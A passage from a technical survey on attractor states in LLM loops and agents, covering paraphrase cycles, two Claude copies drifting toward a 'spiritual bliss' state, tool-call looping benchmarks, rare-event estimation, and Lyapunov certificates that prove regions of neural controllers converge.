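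The paraphrases tended to alternate between two similar groups of wordings. The team measured this by scoring each text's similarity to the one from two rounds earlier, where 1 is an exact repeat and about 0.32 is what they would expect from a text and its direct paraphrase. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. The alternation persisted when the team switched randomly between four prompts or four models. When the model also saw the previous version and had to avoid it, the texts repeated every three rounds instead.

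The team also edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The pattern therefore persists under constant disturbance, but testing whether the loop returns to it would require making one edit and then leaving the loop alone. Because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, each source text presumably has its own cycle, and Wang and colleagues don't measure how many different texts lead to the same one.

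### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model. Anthropic's researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of cases, the conversation soon turned to consciousness or the copies' own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, and many contained emoji, Sanskrit or empty messages. The researchers also analyzed word use in 200 of these 30-turn conversations.

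How often this happens depends on the reference distribution. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. That figure is close to an estimate of finite-time basin stability, with the safety tests as the distribution of initial conditions. When the copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns and usually did not reach the spiritual stage.

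The system card reports no attempt to push a conversation out of this state, so it doesn't show that the conversation would return. The context also grows with every turn. "Attractor" here therefore means a state that conversations commonly reach.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied where 20-turn debates on 20 topics end up. They converted each reply to a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. When a model debated itself, its final replies formed a cluster separate from those of other models, and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar places. They call these clusters "attractor-like". When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. But a new partner changes the environment's rule F, so this comparison doesn't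 test whether the original loop recovers from a push.

### Pushing a loop with extra text

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) tested whether runs recover after new text is inserted. The experiments, mainly on GPT-4o-mini, fed the model's output back as input for 30 steps. Partway through, Kaplanski inserted text written to look like a natural continuation, then checked whether the run ended in its original cluster of similar texts.

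The result depended on how much text the loop kept in its context. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36% of runs ended outside their original cluster after an insertion of 400 tokens, or about 300 words. When it kept everything, about half the runs ended outside it after 400 tokens, and 75–80% after 1,500. With the limited memory, the inserted text dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, so many runs may have recovered simply because the text was no longer in the model's input.

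Even without an insertion, two runs from the same text ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Basins here can therefore only be defined probabilistically, as in Lindner and Hellmann's work on noisy systems. Kaplanski cautions that the clusters don't prove the model has attractors in the classical sense.

### Agents that repeat the same action

Loops during tasks matter more for safety and reliability because they can stop an agent from finishing its work. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as looping if the agent even once repeats an earlier tool call and gets the same result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it kept its full history and in 57.3% when it had to summarise any history longer than 4,096 tokens.

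Losing the record of an action makes the agent much more likely to repeat it. Chen and colleagues took 300 saved histories and sampled the next action eight times from each. The model repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the history included that call, and in 48.8% when they removed it.

Many agents escape from loops. In WikiRace, a game in which the player follows links from one Wikipedia page to another, the current page is a well-defined external state. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those cases. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of medium tasks, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of cases and Llama in 17%. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent working on a mechanical puzzle eventually broke out of its loops but often ran out of moves first. Noisier observations were associated with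 fewer loops, so these loops look more like long transients than strong attractors.

The link between looping and failure is also hard to interpret, because harder tasks may cause both. With summarised histories, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of runs that looped and 68% of runs that didn't, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs that looped and 12% of runs that didn't. But in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 looped more often on longer tasks, in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and 70% on tasks of eleven or more.

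Training a model to avoid loops is a better test of whether loops cause failure. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid repeated calls, its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate hardly changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, so its loops were probably more a symptom of failure than a cause. The same kind of training reduced the larger Qwen3-32B's loop rate from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

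One kind of loop meets the strict definition of an equilibrium or cycle. If a tool call fails without changing the outside world, and the software then deletes the failed attempt from the context, the full state is exactly what it was before the call. An agent that always picks the most likely token will then make the same call forever. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that deleting failed attempts multiplied exact repeats by 2.6.

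Keeping a failed attempt in the context can also cause repetition, because language models tend to copy text in their context. When Gumaan's models chose among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the call and its error message entered the context. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. These models are very small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger agents.

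### What it would take to measure these basins

To estimate an agent's basin stability, a tester needs a distribution over starting prompts and can use a benchmark's task list. Chen and colleagues' loop rate of 57.3%, from 300 tasks, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points and applies only to those tasks and that step limit. Because the model samples its tokens, the tester would also have to run each task several times to distinguish prompts that often lead to loops from prompts that led to one by chance.

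Splitting also needs a score function, and counting repeated actions is an obvious choice. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested an agent on 334 tasks in three text environments and counted a step as repeated from the third time the agent took the same action in the same state. Of the 159 runs with a repeated step, 135 failed, compared with 2 of the other 175. Chen and colleagues found a much weaker separation after a single repeat. Part of the separation may be unavoidable, because an agent that keeps acting in a small world until time runs out is likely to repeat something.

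A language-model agent is easier to restart from a saved state than a robot, because a computer can copy the agent's context exactly. Chen and colleagues drew eight samples from each saved history, which is close to one stage of splitting. Restarting also requires restoring the agent's environment, which is possible in a simulator but not after the agent has sent a real email.

Researchers have applied rare-event methods to language models, mainly to estimate the probability of a particular output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses importance sampling over a defined distribution of inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes the input and uses a less safe model as the proposal distribution. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also fixes the prompt, although it is motivated by rare failures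 among long-running agents. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a form of splitting much like subset simulation.

No published study seems to have combined a prompt distribution, a score function and restarts to measure the basin of an agent's failure loop. Ordinary sampling is enough for agents that loop in half their runs. Splitting would be worth the effort for an agent that gets stuck once in a million tasks, but studies have compared the repeat count with failure only in agents that fail often.

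## Proving that a region contains no failure basin

A certificate is a proof that every starting state in some region of the state space leads to the goal, so no failure basin can overlap that region. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. Cyranka and colleagues used interval arithmetic to prove that a failure cycle exists, and similar computations can prove that a region contains no failures.

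### How a level set traps trajectories

The usual certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The region to certify is a sublevel set of V, the set of all states with V(x) < c. If V falls at every step that starts in this set, the next state also has V below c, so the trajectory can't leave. In an arbitrary region, a trajectory might leave even if V falls at every state.

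Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step:

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x(t))

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the goal. The condition involves only one step, so a tester can check it without simulating whole trajectories. It also limits how long a transient can last.

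In the scalar loop, V = x² with c = 1 certifies the whole basin. From any start within 0.9 of the goal, each step multiplies V by at most 0.82, so κ can be 0.18.

A poor choice of V certifies much less of the basin. For example, two separate copies of the loop, with states x and y, have as their good basin the square in which both states lie between −1 and 1. V = x² + 100y² falls at every step inside the square, but its level sets are flat ellipses. The largest that fits in the square is 2 wide and 0.2 high, and covers 7.9% of it. V = x² + y² gives a disc that covers 79%, and the larger of x² and y² gives the whole square. All three proofs are correct. With 12 copies of the loop, the sum of squares certifies only 0.03% of the basin.

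A certificate also gives a lower bound on the stability threshold d*, which is the radius of the largest ball around the goal that fits inside the certified region. The search for the smallest dangerous push gives an upper bound, because it may have missed a smaller push. In the example with two copies, the ellipse guarantees recovery from any push smaller than 0.1, and the disc from any push smaller than 1, which is the true threshold.

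### Learning a certificate from its counterexamples

Neural controllers rarely have an obvious Lyapunov function V, so researchers train a second network to act as one. V must be positive and must fall along the system's trajectories, and the training loss penalises sampled states that violate either condition. An optimiser then searches for other violations, called counterexamples, and training continues with them included. When the search finds no more, a verifier tries to prove that the conditions hold for every state in the region. If the verifier finds another counterexample, training resumes with that state added.

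Some methods train the controller together with V, which makes a certificate easier to find. To judge a policy that has already been trained, the tester must keep it fixed and train only V. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) simplifies the check by using network designs that make V positive everywhere except at the goal, so the verifier doesn't have to prove this.

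Counterexamples become rare as training succeeds. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) trained a V for a two-joint robot arm with a neural controller. They divided the state space into regions. An early candidate broke the conditions in 545 of them, and a later one in a single region. Their program found a counterexample in that region in 13 seconds. One leading verifier took 53 minutes to find one. Another had found none after an hour, so stopping it then and declaring success would have been a mistake.

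### Bounding the network over small boxes

To prove that V falls everywhere, a verifier has to check whole boxes of states at once. In the scalar loop with V = x², on the box from 0.1 to 0.9, V is at least 0.01 before the step and at most 0.66 after it. These bounds don't show that V falls, because the lower bound comes from one end of the box and the upper bound from the other.

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. In the box from 0.5 to 0.6, V is at least 0.25 before the step and at most 0.17 after it, so it falls at every state in the box. The box from 0.8 to 0.9 is still too wide, but each half of it passes. Splitting boxes until each one passes is called branch and bound.

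The verifier passes the bounds through a neural network one layer at a time, and they can become very loose. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tightens them by also limiting how sharply the network can curve. Yarbrough and colleagues use a V made of flat pieces and check each piece separately, so they only have to bound the curvature of the closed loop.

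A box that contains the goal never passes this kind of check, because V is zero at the goal before the step and the upper bound on V after the step is above zero. Verifiers therefore leave out a small area around the goal. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out states within a millionth of the goal, while some competing methods leave out states within a hundredth or more. A small cycle, like the wobble of the deep cart-pole network, could go unnoticed in the larger area.

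Training on individual counterexamples doesn't make the bounds over boxes tight, so Shi and colleagues train the controller and V on the bounds themselves and split the boxes that fail. For a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, the final verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the previous best method, and the certified region was 16 times larger.

### How far the proofs reach

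*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of evidence: a formal proof, an adversarial search that finds no counterexample, and a sample of trajectories that all converge. For the largest system, a drone with 12 state variables, the researchers could obtain only the weakest level. More than a million sampled trajectories converged, but a longer search found states at which V didn't fall. The learned V is therefore not a valid certificate, although the controller may still be good.

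The table shows some of the largest recent proofs.

| System | State variables | Controller | What the proof covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic model | 10 | None | Convergence from a whole box | 77 seconds, with training of V | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Drone in a vertical plane, discrete time | 6 | Neural | Convergence from a level set | 49 seconds | Shi and colleagues |
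| Drone in a vertical plane, continuous time | 6 | Neural | Trajectories never leave a level set | 58 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Cart-pole, continuous time | 4 | Neural | Trajectories reach a small set around the goal | 21 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | Neural, four layers of 64 units | Convergence from a whole box | 53 minutes, with training of V | Yarbrough and colleagues |

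The epidemic model has the most variables, but it has no controller, and its V is a network with three layers of 8 units. The 58-hour drone proof covers only a thin band at the edge of the level set. This shows that no trajectory leaves the set, but it doesn't rule out a wrong attractor inside.

The number of state variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. For random networks with m units and p state variables, the number of flat pieces grows roughly like mᵖ/p!. With 100 units, that is about 5,000 pieces for two variables, 4 million for four and 1.4 billion for six. Trained networks can have far fewer. Yarbrough and colleagues counted 734 pieces in a LunarLander policy with eight inputs and 128 units, but 6.4 million in another eight-input policy with 512 units. They also proved that checking a V of this kind is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless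 P = NP.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) use a different certificate, a contraction metric, which shows that neighbouring trajectories move closer together. They too describe exact verification as hard to scale to large state spaces and deep networks.

### Regions for policies that have already been trained

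In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar estimate regions for finished policies that control an object's orientation and, in some tasks, its position, in a plane or in space. For V, they use the total squared distance to the goal along the trajectory:

V(x) = d(x)² + V(f(x))

where d is the distance to the goal and f is the closed-loop map. V falls by exactly d² at each step. If the goal attracts nearby states fast enough, V is finite for every start that converges and infinite for every other start, so in principle it can recover the whole basin. In the scalar loop, the total is about 2.3 from a start at 0.9, and it grows without limit as the start approaches 1. A network learns V from this equation using single steps.

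The method works only if the goal is a stable equilibrium, which training doesn't guarantee. Tariq and colleagues first shift each policy's output by a constant to make the goal an equilibrium, then test its stability by linear analysis. Of 48 policies, 39 passed. The method gives no region for the other nine, although six of them had settled near the goal before the shift, with median orientation errors of 8 to 10 degrees.

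Adding 55 cases in which faulty actuators scale or rotate the commands gave 94 closed loops. No estimated region contained a sampled start that failed to converge. This is weak evidence for 69 of the loops, because every sampled start in the searched area converged, so any region there would have passed. On the other 25, between 0.002% and 0.64% of evenly spread starts failed, all outside the estimated regions.

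The true basins were often larger than the regions. The coordinates break down at a rotation of half a turn, so the search for regions covered only a ball around the goal. This ball held between 65% and 88% of the task's starts. On 31 of the 39 policies without actuator faults, the region filled the ball to within sampling accuracy. The worst case was a policy that controls position and orientation in space, whose region held 52.5% of starts though 99.987% converged in simulation.

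Only the regions for rotation in a plane, which has one state variable, have a formal proof. The other regions were checked only by sampling and adversarial search. On 60 of the 94 loops, the search found violations that 1.2 million samples had missed. On one loop, another search with different settings found two violations that both main runs had missed.

For one planar policy, two simpler Lyapunov functions gave regions that reached slightly past a second equilibrium. A system that starts at that equilibrium stays there, so those regions are wrong. The samples and the adversarial search both missed the error because the overshoot was less than 10⁻⁵ radians.

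### Why sampling V is different from sampling trajectories

Tariq and colleagues also tested a million new states on each loop. On 93 loops, none of those inside the region violated the conditions, which limits violations to about 14 millionths of the ball with very high confidence. But this doesn't limit the share of starts that fail. Suppose V has a second dip with a wrong attractor at the bottom. V can fall at every nearby state except the attractor itself. Random sampling would almost never find this single violation, even if the attractor's basin filled half the region.

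Simulating full trajectories from random starts would quickly find that large basin. It could still miss a small one, so passing both checks is better evidence than passing either one, but does not prove that the region contains no failure basin.

### A proof about a model

A certificate applies to the model of the closed loop, and the real machine may differ from that model. If the cubic term in the real scalar loop were 21% stronger than in the model, its basin would end at 0.91. Trajectories starting between 0.91 and 1 would then diverge, even though the proof is correct for the model. Proving the condition for every cubic strength up to 21% above the model's would certify a smaller region, from −0.91 to 0.91, for all of them.

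The model may itself be a neural network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability test in which a small network approximates the motion of a drone. Using this approximation makes the problem easier for verifiers, but the proof does not cover the approximation error.

Tariq and colleagues tested whether regions computed without a fault still met the conditions after an actuator fault rotated the commands. On 21 of 32 loops, the region violated the conditions at sampled states. Every sampled start in those regions still converged, but without the certificate, convergence was supported only for the simulated starts. Computing a new region took 2.5 to 6.7 hours for each faulty loop that needed training.

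Uncertified states are often harmless, and may be uncertified only because the chosen V has the wrong shape or the verifier's bounds are too loose. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height with a magnet. V also decreases at many states outside the certified level set, which suggests that the real basin of attraction is larger.

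### Sampling only what the proof leaves out

A certificate and a search work well together because the search can ignore the certified region. Let c be the probability that a start drawn from the reference distribution lies in that region, and let r be the failure probability among the remaining starts. The overall failure probability is then

p = (1 − c)r

If a certificate proves that a fraction c of starts is safe, the probability of failure p is at most 1 − c, even without any simulation. For example, if the certificate covers 99% of starts, p is at most 1%.

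Showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ still takes about three million random starts without a failure, but the tester can count those in the certified region as successes and simulate only the others. If c is 99%, that leaves about 30,000 starts to simulate. Checking whether a start is in the region takes much less time than simulating it. In Tariq and colleagues' study, evaluating V took 1.7 to 3.4 microseconds per start, while simulating 600 steps took 0.5 to 1 millisecond.

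The number of simulations saved depends on how much the certificate covers. Even if the 52.5% region in their worst case had a formal proof, the tester would still need about 1.4 million simulations. Certifying the 0.03% region in the example with 12 copies of the scalar loop would save almost no simulations.

Once a simulated trajectory enters the certified region, it must converge, so the tester can record a success and end the run. Runs that haven't entered the region by the time limit may be long transients. The tester can also confine importance sampling, splitting or adversarial search to the uncertified initial states, where any failure basin must lie.

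In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) study hand-designed controllers that steer a vehicle onto a path, but whose formulas break down in some states, such as when a wheeled vehicle stops or a drone has no thrust. They verify the inner layer of their estimated region of attraction by branch and bound, and test the learned outer layer on samples.

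Together, the layers covered 72.0% of the simulated basin for a wheeled vehicle following a circle, 83.4% for the same vehicle following a wave, and 19.1% for a drone with six state variables. The inner layer is a level set of a known quadratic function. On its own, that function covered at most 11.3%, 4.0% and 0.0% of the three basins, so most of the estimate appears to depend on samples. A tester can therefore skip simulations without adding risk only for starts in the inner layer.
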